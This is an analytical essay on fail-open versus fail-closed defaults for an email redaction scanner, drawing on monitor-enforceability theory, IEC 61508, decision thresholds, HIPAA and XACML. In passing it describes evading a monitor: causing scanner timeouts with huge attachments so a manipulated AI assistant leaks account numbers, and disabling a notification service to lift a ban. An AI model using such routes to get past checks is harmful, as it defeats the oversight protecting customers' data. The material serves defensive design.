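A better design holds the email until the outcome is known. Databases face a similar problem when several machines must all make a change or none can. In a widely used method called two-phase commit, a coordinating machine first checks whether every participant can make the change, and sends the final instruction to make it only if all of them can. The participants keep logs so they can recover after a crash. In rare cases, a person still has to intervene in the recovery, and the change may have to wait until then.

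While the company can still stop the email, it should by default hold it if the redaction is unconfirmed, just as it would if the redaction had failed. In both cases the scanner has found an account number, and the company has no evidence that the number is gone. The records should still distinguish between the two, because marking an unconfirmed redaction as failed could lead the company to tell a customer about a leak that never happened.

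Even if the redaction service almost always works, an operator can't assume that a missing reply was lost on the way back. Suppose the service carries out 990 of every 1,000 orders and never replies to the other ten, and five of the 990 replies get lost. The email software then gets no reply to 15 orders, and in ten of those cases the account number is still in the text. The service succeeds on 99% of all orders but only a third of those that get no reply. With a worse network and a better service, most of the orders without a reply would have been carried out. The operator therefore needs to know that second rate, which somebody can estimate by inspecting a sample of the orders that got no reply.

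### What a monitor can enforce

Some interventions fail because no monitor could have carried them out. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider set out to define exactly which policies a program can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs. Unlike the monitors in runtime verification, which only report a verdict, these monitors see each action just before it happens and stop the program if the action would break the policy.

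Such a monitor can enforce only what theorists call safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Every violation of such a rule occurs at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The monitor also has to decide from what has happened so far, since it has no information about what the program will do next.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors with more options, which they called edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program did not take. Blocking an email means suppressing the "send" action, and redacting it means also inserting a new "send" with changed text.

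These models leave open whether the monitor has power over the action in question. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), therefore divide actions into those that a monitor can control and those that it can only observe. Their standard example of the second kind is the tick of a clock, because no program can stop time. If τ is the sequence of actions so far, a is the next action and P is the set of sequences that the policy allows, the monitor works as follows:

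- if τ followed by a is in P, the action goes ahead;
- if it is not in P and the monitor can control a, the monitor stops the program;
- if it is not in P and the monitor can only observe a, the monitor detects the violation but cannot prevent it.

A policy is enforceable if a monitor of this kind can prevent every violation without stopping a program that has complied with the policy. Basin and colleagues compare two policies. One requires a delivery within three time units of every request, and the other forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor receives a tick whenever a time unit passes, and both policies use a fourth tick to ensure that three full units have passed.

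Take the delivery policy first, and suppose the monitor has seen

request, tick, tick, tick

The program has not yet broken the policy, because the delivery could still come before the next tick. If the monitor stopped the program now, it might stop one that was about to deliver on time. But if the next event is a fourth tick, the program has broken the policy and the monitor could not have prevented it, so the policy is unenforceable.

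For the login policy, suppose the monitor has seen

fail, tick, tick

The monitor cannot undo the failure or speed up the clock. The login policy is still enforceable, because the program can break it only by allowing a login, and the monitor can refuse every login until it has counted four ticks. Both policies are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but enforceability depends on whether the monitor controls the action that completes a violation.

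The same distinction applies to mitigations. "Redact the account number within two seconds" is like the delivery policy, since a monitor can record a missed deadline but can't prevent it. "Do not send the email until someone has confirmed the redaction" is like the login policy, because the monitor can prevent a violation by blocking the email. A company that wants to rely on a monitor should write its rule in the second form, although an email may then wait indefinitely if the confirmation never comes.

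The actions a monitor can control depend on where it is in the system. Basin and colleagues give the example of an administrator who assigns permissions to users. Most parts of a computer system can observe the change but not prevent it, although they can still block what the user tries to do next. Similarly, the company's email software can control an email until the mail server has passed it on, after which the software can only observe.

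A program can determine whether a policy is enforceable if a finite-state machine can express the policy, although the computation may be very slow for large policies. No program can do this for every policy in the broader class that context-free grammars describe.

The theory assumes that a controllable action stays controllable, so the program stops whenever the monitor decides to stop it. Basin and colleagues state that they do not formalise how the monitor intercepts actions. In a real system, interception can fail, as it did when large integers caused tool calls to bypass Oathpost's decision point. A proof that a policy is enforceable shows that a suitable monitor could exist, not that the installed one works, so the system still needs tests and confirmations.

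### Failure classes in industrial safety

IEC 61508 deals with equipment that may fail before anyone needs it. The standard is built around safety functions, such as closing a valve when a tank is too full, and classifies failures by their effect on these functions. A safe failure, such as one that shuts the plant down safely, does not compromise the safety function. A dangerous failure prevents the function from working or otherwise compromises safety. It is "detected" if the system's automatic tests find it and "undetected" if they don't.

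Engineers express how often each kind of failure occurs as a rate λ. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic tests detect:

diagnostic coverage = λ_DD / λ_D

where λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of detected ones. Suppose a shut-off valve has two dangerous failures per million hours on average, and the tests detect 1.8 of them. The diagnostic coverage is 1.8 / 2 = 90%, which leaves 0.2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours.

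These few undetected failures account for most of the risk, because they last much longer. In the method that *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) describes, the probability that a single valve will not work when needed is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the average time for which a failure lasts. If a technician tests the valve fully once a year, an undetected failure lasts half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. Suppose that a repair takes eight hours, and that the automatic tests find the failures they can detect almost at once. Then

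- undetected failures contribute 0.2 × 4,388 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.00088;
- detected failures contribute 1.8 × 8 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.00001.

The valve will therefore fail on about one occasion in 1,100. Without automatic tests, all its dangerous failures would go unnoticed until the yearly test, and the valve would fail on about one occasion in 114.

The automatic tests can break down too. Analog Devices, a chip manufacturer, points out on its engineering blog that a broken test is not itself a dangerous failure under the standard's definition, since the valve can still close. But if the test fails silently, any later fault in the valve will also go undetected. The confirmation step for a redaction has the same weakness. If the program that rereads the finished text stops running, it will raise no alarms, just as if every redaction had succeeded.

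Detection also achieves nothing unless something happens next. IEC notes that its calculations assume that the system operates safely after detecting an otherwise dangerous fault. The draft therefore specifies what has to follow, depending on whether the system has spare capacity and how often it needs the safety function:

- If the faulty subsystem can lose a part and still work, the system must go to a safe state, or isolate the faulty part and continue during the repair. If the repair takes longer than the calculations assumed, the system must go to a safe state.
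- If there is no spare part and the safety function is rarely needed, the system must go to a safe state, or the operators must complete the repair within the assumed time. During the repair, other measures must reduce the risk at least as much as the intact system would have done.
- If there is no spare part and the safety function is needed often or continuously, the system must go to a safe state.

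The 2010 edition of the IEC standard kept a clause on how systems must behave when they detect a fault. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the changes include new requirements for diagnostic functions (IEC, 2026). A draft amendment to a related standard, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), would let certain machines keep running with a faulty part isolated, but only for a limited time that the designers estimated beforehand.

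IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) notes in its definitions that some safe states exist only as long as the equipment remains under continuous control. At Three Mile Island, for example, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but decaying material in the fuel still produced about 6% as much heat as the reactor had before the shutdown, so the core needed cooling for as long as that heat continued.

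Safety functions in IEC 61508 run from the sensor to the valve, so the standard does not separate checks from mitigations as the email example suggests. A dead sensor or a stuck valve is a dangerous failure if it leaves the tank unprotected. Whether a failure counts as safe or dangerous also depends on the rest of the design. A scanner crash is a safe failure if the email software holds every unscanned email, but a dangerous one if the software sends them.

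However, the standard distinguishes between a safety function that is broken and one that is broken when needed. It allows time for repairs only if the system has spare capacity or is unlikely to need the function before the repair is finished. The need has already arisen when a redaction fails, because the account number is in the text, but probably not when a single scan times out.

A long scanner outage is riskier than a single timeout. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an account number and the company sends 5,000 emails a day. Any one unscanned email is almost certainly harmless, but a day without the scanner would let through about five account numbers. By the standard's reasoning, the company should hold its emails during a long outage or find a substitute for the scanner, such as having employees read the emails before they go out.

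## Why the defaults differ: probability, cost and responsibility

In the email example so far, the scanner has always been right. A real scanner also flags parcel and invoice numbers, so the digits left in the text after a failed redaction may or may not be an account number. The company can be certain that the redaction failed but unsure whether the email would do any harm. A case for different defaults therefore has to compare two probabilities and consider how bad each possible mistake would be.

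### The threshold for stopping

Let p be the probability that an email contains an account number, given everything the company knows about it. Let H be the cost of sending an email that contains one, and B the cost of holding an email that does not. In the simplest version, sending a harmless email and holding a harmful one cost nothing. Sending then costs p·H on average and holding costs (1 − p)·B, so the company should hold the email if

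p·H > (1 − p)·B

Adding p·B to both sides gives p·(B + H) > B, so the company should hold the email if

p > B / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a leak is 50 times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the company does not have to express either one in money.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* restates Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which gives a value to each of four outcomes (ill or healthy, treated or untreated) and finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. Here, H is what an ill patient gains from treatment and B is what a healthy patient loses from it. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat for malaria even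 when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

The formula assumes that stopping has some downside. If B were zero, the threshold would be zero and the company would hold every email that had any chance of containing an account number. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* makes the corresponding assumption for medicine, on the ground that every treatment does some harm. B can also exceed H, as it may for a medical device with no safe state.

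*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states that a program should assign each example to the class with the lowest expected cost, using the probability of each class given that example. If a scan of an email times out, the timeout is a fact about that email, so these probabilities must be conditioned on it.

### The email example in numbers

Suppose that 0.1% of the company's emails contain an account number. The scanner flags 90% of these, and it also flags 1% of the harmless emails. Of 100,000 emails, 100 contain an account number and the scanner flags 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The precision, or share of flagged emails that are in fact harmful, is

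90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%

So about eleven of every twelve flagged emails are harmless. Let B be 1, and assume for now that timeouts and redaction errors are equally likely whether or not an email contains an account number. The average costs are then as follows.

| What the company knows | p | Sending, H = 50 | Sending, H = 5,000 | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scan found nothing | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
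| The scan timed out | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5 | 1.0 |
| The scanner flagged the email and the redaction failed | 8.3% | 4.1 | 413 | 0.9 |

With H = 50, the company should hold the email whose redaction failed but send the unscanned one, since 0.1% is far below the 2% threshold. With H = 5,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%, so the company should hold both, even though the two failures differ as much as before.

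The company can apply this with a rough estimate of how much worse a leak is than a needless hold. It should hold the email after a failed redaction if a leak is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless hold, and hold the unscanned email if a leak is more than 999 times as bad. Between those figures, it should hold the email after a failed redaction but send the unscanned one. The second figure is 90 times the first because the scanner is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful email as a harmless one, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90. A better scanner therefore widens the range in which different defaults make sense, while a scanner that flagged both kinds of email equally often would leave no such range.

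If a leak cost more than about 9,900 times as much as a needless hold, the company should hold even the emails in which the scanner found nothing, because the scanner misses one account number in ten. The company would then need a better scanner or a different way to reach its customers, since changing the default would not solve the problem.

A precision of 8.3% is typical of searches for rare events, even for a scanner that catches 90% of account numbers. In an example from *Intrusion Detection*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas, 1% of network traffic is an attack and a detector classifies 90% of both attacks and normal connections correctly, so about 92% of its alarms are false. Axelsson (1999) argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. For the email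 scanner, catching every account number would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, but flagging 0.1% of harmless emails instead of 1% would raise it to 47%.

The same calculation applies to an unconfirmed redaction. If q is the probability that the redaction did not take effect, the email still contains an account number with probability p·q. The service in the earlier example had failed to carry out two-thirds of the orders it left unanswered. Using that fraction for q and 8.3% for p gives 5.5%, so the company should hold the email if H = 50. The calculation would favour sending it if q were below about 24%. In practice, it would be better to fetch the text and look at it, which takes almost no effort.

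Retrying after a timeout also takes little time. Sending an unscanned email causes an average loss of 0.05, and a second scan would avoid 90% of that, or 0.045, so a short delay is worthwhile if it causes a smaller loss than 0.045. A sensible policy might be to rescan the email once or twice, then send it if the scans still time out.

### Timeouts that harmful messages cause

The case for sending the unscanned email assumed that timeouts happen at random. Suppose instead that someone is manipulating the AI assistant to steal account numbers and has learned that a huge attachment makes the scanner time out. Half of the harmful emails now cause a timeout, compared with 0.1% of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 emails, the scanner times out on 50 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so the probability of harm after a timeout is

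50 / (50 + 100) ≈ 33%

This is far above the threshold of 2%, so the company should hold the unscanned email. The attack also makes the scanner's flags less informative. Only 50 harmful emails still get a full scan, and the scanner flags 45 of them and about 998 harmless ones, so its precision is 4.3%. A timeout is now a stronger sign of harm than a flag. If a leak were only ten times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold would be 9%. The company should then hold the email after a timeout and send it after a failed redaction, which is the reverse of the usual advice.

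Much less manipulation than this would change the default. With H = 50, the company should hold unscanned emails once a harmful email is about 20 times as likely to time out as a harmless one. If 0.1% of harmless emails time out, that threshold is reached when 2% of harmful emails do. In every 100,000 emails, two thefts that cause timeouts would be enough.

The harm from a leak may rise at the same time. The simplest form of the medical model assumes that the probability of a disease is unrelated to the values of the outcomes, but *The threshold model revisited* also considers cases in which they are related. An induced timeout is probably such a case. An account number emailed to the wrong customer by mistake may never do any damage, but a thief who stops the scanner to get the number presumably plans to use it.

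The company could estimate p by having someone read a random sample of the emails that timed out. If 2% or more of them contained an account number, the chance of finding none in a sample of 150 would be less than 5%. A clean sample of that size is fairly good evidence that the company is below the threshold, but only for the period it covers, because a thief may discover the trick later.

The default also affects p. While the company holds unscanned emails, a thief gains nothing by causing timeouts and will probably stop. Nearly all timeouts sampled during this period will be harmless, so a more lenient default could seem justified even though it would make causing timeouts worthwhile again. The company needs to know how often timeouts would be harmful under the default it is considering, and it can't learn that from records collected under a different one. Certificate revocation is a real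 example, since the attackers against whom the check mattered most could also block it.

### Why redacting does not imply blocking

The argument can also fail on the other side, because a failed redaction does not always justify holding an email. Suppose the company uses a cheaper scanner that still catches 90% of account numbers but flags about 9% of harmless emails. Its precision is 1%. Redacting a flagged email costs 0.1, since a customer occasionally loses a parcel number and has to write back for it. With H = 50, leaving the digits in the text costs 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 on average, so redaction is clearly worthwhile. If the redaction fails, the average costs are

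- 0.5 for sending the email as it is;
- 0.99 for holding it.

The company should send the email, although it had decided to redact the digits and knows that they are still there.

Redaction is worthwhile when p·H is greater than 0.1, which means when p is above 0.2%. Holding the email is worthwhile only when p is above 2%. A log entry showing that the software ordered a redaction is evidence only that p was above 0.2%. If p was between 0.2% and 2% and the redaction fails, the right response is to send the email anyway. The milder an intervention is, the less its use implies that a harsher one is justified. A program that handles redaction errors therefore needs a record of how strong the evidence was, which an order that reads only "redact" does not contain.

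A person who reads the email offers a third choice. Medicine has a place for this in its version of the model. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a test threshold, below which a disease is too unlikely to investigate, and a treatment threshold, above which a doctor can start treatment without a test. Suppose a careful reading costs 0.2 and always settles whether the digits are an account number. With H = 50 and B = 1, the company should

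- send the email unread if p is below 0.4%, because the expected leak costs less than the reading;
- hold it unread if p is above 80%, because a needless hold is then so unlikely that reading the email is not worth the effort;
- have someone read it in all other cases.

An accidental timeout (0.1%) still does not justify having an employee read the email. A failed redaction (8.3%), a failed redaction with the cheaper scanner (1%) and an induced timeout (33%) all do. So with the cheaper scanner, sending the email after a failed redaction is better than holding it, but having an employee read it is better than either if one is available.

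### Consistency, rarity and warning signs

Some arguments for holding an email after a failed redaction don't depend on p. One is that the company has decided the number must not go out, so sending it because a program crashed would be inconsistent with that decision. The strength of this argument depends on whether the company made redaction a condition of sending, as in "Send this email, but only without the number." A policy of "Send this email, and remove the number if you can" allows the email to go out even if redaction fails, and the weak scanner example shows that such a policy can be reasonable.

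The policy's author may have had reasons that the calculation leaves out, as with a duty to scan every email. For example, the author may have promised a bank not to send account numbers in plain text. This possibility is a reason to follow the author's policy, but it doesn't help the author decide what the policy should be.

A second argument for holding these emails is that redactions seldom fail, so holding them does little harm in total. Rare failures also mean that holding prevents few leaks. The threshold compares harms for one email, so the number of emails matters only if it changes one of those harms. It probably does here. At 5,000 emails a day, the original scanner flags about 54, and if one redaction in 100 fails, the company has to hold roughly one email every two days. An employee can easily read that email and release it within minutes if it is harmless, so B will be well below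 1. During a scanner outage, nobody could read 5,000 emails a day, and the delay would grow with the queue.

This advantage shrinks if the redaction service breaks down completely, because all 54 emails flagged each day would then need attention. A small team could still manage that, but it might not manage the 450 or so that the cheaper scanner flags each day.

A failed redaction may also be a sign that the redaction service is broken. Suppose the service is broken 1% of the time, fails on every order when it is broken, and otherwise fails on 1% of orders by chance. After one failure, the probability that the service is broken rises from 1% to about 50%. After two failures in a row, it is about 99%. The company should then expect every later redaction to fail too, and stop relying on the service until someone repairs it.

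This is a good reason to raise an alarm and to hold later flagged emails. It is a weaker reason to hold the first one, because a broken server does not make that email's digits any more likely to be an account number. The cause of the failure may change that probability, p. It goes up if redaction failed because someone had hidden the digits in unusual formatting, and down if redaction failed because the text no longer contained the string that the scanner had reported. A run of scanner timeouts is also a warning sign, so the argument does not favour different defaults unless the redaction failure suggests something worse. It might, for example, if the redaction step runs on the same machine as the component that is supposed to hold emails.

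### Degrees of knowledge in criminal law

Many people would blame a company more for sending an email it knew was dangerous than for sending one it had failed to scan, even if the damage was the same. The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four states of mind, from most to least serious: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Proof of a more serious state also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one. Leaking an account number by mistake is not usually a crime, but the definitions are useful as a scale of blame.

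| State of mind | Definition | The email |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Nobody notices for a month that the scanner is switched off |
| Recklessness | A person consciously disregards such a risk | A manager suspects that someone is causing the timeouts and releases the emails anyway |
| Knowledge | A person is aware that a fact exists, or is practically certain of a result | An employee recognises the account number and sends the email |

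Purpose, the most serious level of fault, would require someone to send the email in order to leak the number. Negligence and recklessness also require the behaviour to be a gross deviation from what a reasonable or law-abiding person would do.

An operator who sends the email after the redaction fails is more likely to have acted recklessly than knowingly. The company knows that the digits are still in the text, but the probability that they are an account number is only 8.3%. The Code counts awareness of a "high probability" of a fact as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist, and 8.3% is hardly a high probability. If the scanner were nearly always right, the same act would count as knowing.

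An accidental timeout may not even amount to negligence. A risk of 0.1% may not be substantial, and with H = 50 it is justified, because the expected loss from holding the email is 20 times that from sending it. Deciding whether a risk is "unjustifiable" involves roughly the same weighing of losses as setting the threshold. The requirement of a gross deviation leaves some room for error, so an operator is not reckless just for setting the threshold slightly too high.

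Another difficulty is that nobody decides whether to send each email, because an engineer decided for all of them by writing the default, possibly years earlier. If 0.1% of the company's 5,000 daily emails time out and the software sends them all, it will leak an account number about once every 200 days. The engineer can be practically certain that this will happen eventually, without knowing which email it will be. Sending emails after failed redactions would leak an account number about every 22 days. On this view, the engineer knows in advance that both kinds of leak will happen, and the only difference between them is how often they do.

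Few people would accept that conclusion in full. A firm that builds tunnels can also be nearly certain that some worker will be injured over the years, and we don't usually say that it knowingly injured that worker. Still, a company that chose to send unscanned emails can't claim that the eventual leak was unexpected, even if it can say that it didn't know about the particular email.

### Penalties and presumptions under HIPAA

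The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical records, attaches financial penalties to such grades. It applies to organisations such as hospitals and health insurers and to the firms that handle data for them. eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out four tiers. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), which the US Department of Health and Human Services published in January, gives the amounts per violation.

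| Tier | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation did not know of the violation and would not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 | $73,011 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |

These amounts still apply because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

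The minimum penalty is about 500 times as high in the last tier as in the first, but the maximum is the same for the first three. Knowledge therefore mainly affects how lenient the department can be. The department has also reduced the penalties for lesser fault by lowering the yearly limits for all tiers except uncorrected wilful neglect, according to *HHS Announces Reduced Annual Limits on Civil Money Penalties* (2019), an article by the law firm ZwillGen.

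HIPAA's tiers group mental states somewhat differently from the Model Penal Code. "Reasonable cause" covers organisations that knew, or should have known, that their conduct was a violation, provided they did not act with wilful neglect, which means a "conscious, intentional failure or reckless indifference". So some knowing violations fall in the same tier as negligent ones, and some reckless violations fall in the same tier as deliberate ones.

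The penalty depends heavily on what an organisation does after it learns of a violation. An organisation in either wilful-neglect tier has 30 days from the date it knew, or should have known, to correct the violation. If there was no wilful neglect, correcting it within that time rules out a penalty, and the department can allow longer. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, and 30 days at the minimum penalty for uncorrected wilful neglect reach the yearly limit. The department also considers whether a violation resembles earlier ones and whether the organisation tried to correct those. A hospital whose redaction step has failed ten times is therefore in a worse position at the eleventh failure than at the first, even if each failure leaks the same amount.

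These rules support a strict response to failures that somebody has discovered. They do not support the idea that the law is always lenient when the facts are uncertain. Under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a disclosure that the privacy rules do not permit counts as a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that someone has compromised the information. It has to consider at least

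- what the information was and how easily someone could identify the patient;
- who received it;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

If an organisation can't show a low probability that patient data was compromised, it must notify the patients no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. It must also notify them if it doesn't investigate at all.

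The department explained this presumption in the Federal Register's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013). An earlier version had required notification only if there was a significant risk of harm to the patient, and some organisations had apparently read this as a much higher bar than the department intended. About 60 of the 70 comments on the point still wanted to keep the earlier test, and some warned that unnecessary letters would make patients anxious and eventually indifferent. Some critics instead wanted notification after every improper disclosure. The department agreed that needless letters were a concern and rejected that rule, but it placed the burden of proof on the organisation.

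The department's examples show how the presumption works. If a hospital sends a fax to the wrong doctor, who calls to say he has destroyed it, the hospital may be able to show a low probability that the information was compromised. It may also be able to show this if a stolen laptop is recovered and an examination shows that nobody opened the files. A letter sent to the wrong person is different if she opened it and read enough to see that it was not for her, because she has then viewed the information.

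A low threshold for notification makes sense because a needless letter does little harm, while a patient who never learns of a real breach may be seriously harmed. But HIPAA's presumption of a breach applies only after the organisation has made a disclosure it should not have made, when it is still uncertain whether anyone has seen or misused the information. This is like an email sent after a failed redaction, when nobody knows whether the recipient has read it. After a timed-out scan, nobody knows whether the email contained anything improper in the first place. HIPAA's strictness about uncertainty over the consequences of a known failure is therefore compatible with a more lenient default for unscanned emails.

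The rules also leave little time for doubts about whether a breach has occurred. In the Federal Register (2009), the department rejected a proposal to treat suspected breaches as undiscovered until the organisation had confirmed all the facts. The 60 days start when the organisation first knows of the incident, even if it is unclear whether the incident is a breach. They are an outer limit, so an organisation that has all the information it needs on day 10 but waits until day 60 to send the letters has delayed unreasonably. If a missing laptop turns up the next day in another secure office, no letters are necessary. A hospital with an unconfirmed redaction would be wise to treat the lost reply as the start of the 60 days.

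### The incentive not to look

If companies face stricter rules about failures they know of, they may prefer not to know. On the earlier figures, a company without a scanner leaks 100 account numbers in every 100,000 emails and knows about none of them. A company that scans its emails, but still sends the 1% of flagged emails whose redaction fails, leaks the ten numbers that the scanner misses and on average 0.9 that it flagged. If the fine for a leak after a known failure were more than 100 times the fine for any other leak, the second company would pay more in fines than the first, although it leaked about a ninth as many numbers.

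Economists have studied a similar problem with dangerous products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses a model in which firms can investigate how risky their products are and may or may not have to disclose what they learn. Given what firms already know, consumers are better off if disclosure is mandatory. But firms investigate more if they can withhold bad findings, and this effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society as a whole. The result holds both when firms are not liable for harm and when they are liable only for negligence.

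The company with the scanner could, however, avoid the heavier fines by holding the emails whose redaction failed. It would leak ten account numbers and pay less than the company without a scanner, however severe the fine for known failures. For every 100,000 emails, holding the failed ones costs about 10 and redacting the rest costs about 110. With H = 50, the scanner prevents leaks that would cost about 4,500, so scanning is worthwhile for a company that bears the cost of its leaks. If customers bear that cost and nobody can trace the leaks back to the company, it loses 120 by scanning and gains nothing.

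The problem is therefore mostly that the company does not pay for leaks it doesn't know about. One remedy is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes regardless of what it knew. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms under strict liability are indifferent about revealing what they know, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. In the email case, strict liability would remove the advantage of ignorance, as long as victims could find out where the leak came from. That would be hard, because a customer whose account number appears in a fraud may have given it to dozens of firms.

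Another remedy is to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a firm that had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. According to FindLaw's summary of the judgment, wilful blindness requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court intended this to be narrower than recklessness, where a defendant "merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk", in a passage of the judgment quoted by the law firm Day Pitney.

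Wilful blindness covers people who suspect something specific, but not ordinary indifference. A manager who switches off the scanner after hearing that an employee is sending out account numbers would probably meet both of its requirements. But a company that never buys a scanner has done nothing to avoid learning about any particular email, and with a base rate of 0.1% it has no reason to believe that a given email probably contains an account number.

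A duty to look fills much of this gap. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is liable for a failure to act only if the law defining the offence expressly covers it or some law imposes a duty to act, so a company without such a duty can often ignore the risk without being liable. HIPAA imposes a duty indirectly, by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. The department concluded in the Federal Register (2009) that organisations therefore need "reasonable systems for discovery of breaches". An organisation that would have known of a violation with reasonable diligence also can't qualify for the lowest penalty tier, so a hospital that switches off its scanner can't rely on that tier's $145 minimum.

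The same incentive affects the choice of defaults inside a company. If the software sends every email after a timeout, the team that runs the scanner has little reason to make it faster, and a sales department that dislikes redactions may be glad when it is slow. The team responsible for redactions could also avoid confirmed failures by removing the step that confirms them. Holding every email with an unconfirmed redaction addresses this, because removing the confirmation step would then stop all redacted mail. For timeouts, the company could allow a fixed number of unscanned emails per week and hold the rest, so that a slow scanner would eventually cause trouble for the people who can fix it.

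## How the two defaults are written into a system

A company that wants to send an email after a timed-out scan but hold it after a failed redaction has to write both rules in a form its software can follow. XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), published by the standards body OASIS, is one standard that covers both cases. Organisations use it to write rules about who may do what with their data. It specifies how software derives a decision from those rules, and what should happen if there is no usable decision or if a decision comes with conditions the software can't meet.

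### Four decisions and their obligations

XACML keeps the decision point separate from the enforcement point, which in the email example is the email software. The software sends the decision point a set of attributes, such as the recipient and the result of the scan, and gets back one of four decisions:

- Permit, which allows the action;
- Deny, which forbids it;
- Indeterminate, if the decision point could not evaluate the request, for example because an attribute was missing or the network failed while it was fetching a policy;
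- NotApplicable, if no policy covers the request.

A timed-out scan should produce Indeterminate, but by default it may not. Suppose one rule denies any email whose scan result includes "account number", and another permits every email that no rule denies. If the scan times out, the decision point treats the missing result as an empty list, unless the rule marks the scan result as a required attribute. An empty list doesn't include "account number", so the denying rule doesn't apply and the decision is Permit. Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem when a missing bot score reached their rules as a 0.

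The newest draft of the rules, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), records what a failed rule could have decided. A rule that could only have denied the request yields "Indeterminate{D}", and one that could only have permitted it yields "Indeterminate{P}". This helps the decision point work out which failures matter. If the scan rule fails but another rule denies the email because of its recipient, the decision can still be Deny. However, the decision point removes the letter before it replies, so the reply doesn't show the email software whether the failed rule might have blocked the email.

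A Permit or a Deny can come with obligations, which are actions the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision. An obligation has an identifier and may have arguments, for example "redact" and the position of the digits. XACML has no standard list of obligations, so the policy's writer and the email software's builders must agree on what "redact" means. Each obligation is tied to either Permit or Deny, so an Indeterminate can't carry one. A policy therefore can't use an obligation to have unscanned emails logged or counted, and the software's builders have to add that themselves.

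XACML also has "advice", which looks like an obligation, but the enforcement point may ignore it. A policy author can attach an obligation to a Permit if an email may be sent only without the number, or advice if the number should be removed where possible but the email may be sent regardless.

### Three kinds of enforcement point

Version 3.0 of XACML describes three kinds of enforcement point, which differ in how they handle failures.

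| Reply from the decision point | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate | Undefined | Deny | Permit |
| NotApplicable | Undefined | Deny | Permit |
| Permit, with an obligation that the enforcement point cannot meet | Do not permit | Deny | Permit |
| Deny, with an obligation that the enforcement point cannot meet | Unclear | Deny | Permit |

The base enforcement point may permit access only if "it understands and it can and will discharge those obligations". This gives it a fixed rule for the failed redaction, but it has none for the inconclusive check. A draft of version 4.0 that OASIS dated September 2024 still leaves its behaviour on an Indeterminate result "undefined". In February 2026 the committee moved these rules into ACAL, whose draft also leaves the behaviour undefined. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026)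 now covers only how to write ACAL policies in XML.

Each biased version of the enforcement point treats both emails the same way. The deny-biased version holds them, and the permit-biased version sends them. Either may ask another decision point or resubmit the request with more information before falling back on its bias. A company that wants different defaults has to build a base enforcement point and add its own rule for Indeterminate.

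The company could also avoid using an obligation by having its policy deny any email that contains an account number. The software would then redact the email, scan the new text and ask for another decision. If the redaction failed, the second scan would find the digits again and the decision would still be Deny, which even a permit-biased enforcement point obeys when no obligation comes with it. But if the redaction failed, the second scan timed out and the decision was Indeterminate, a permit-biased enforcement point would send the email with the number still in it.

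The last row of the table applies when, for example, a policy forbids emails to a certain address and requires the software to notify the security team of each attempt, but the notification service is down. A base enforcement point "shall deny access only if" it can meet the obligation. Dent, in *Obligations*, a message to the committee, takes this to mean that the enforcement point permits access if it cannot. On that reading, anyone who can disable the notification service can also lift the ban. When a student asked about failed obligations for both Permit and Deny, a 2012 reply on an OASIS mailing list explained only the Permit case.

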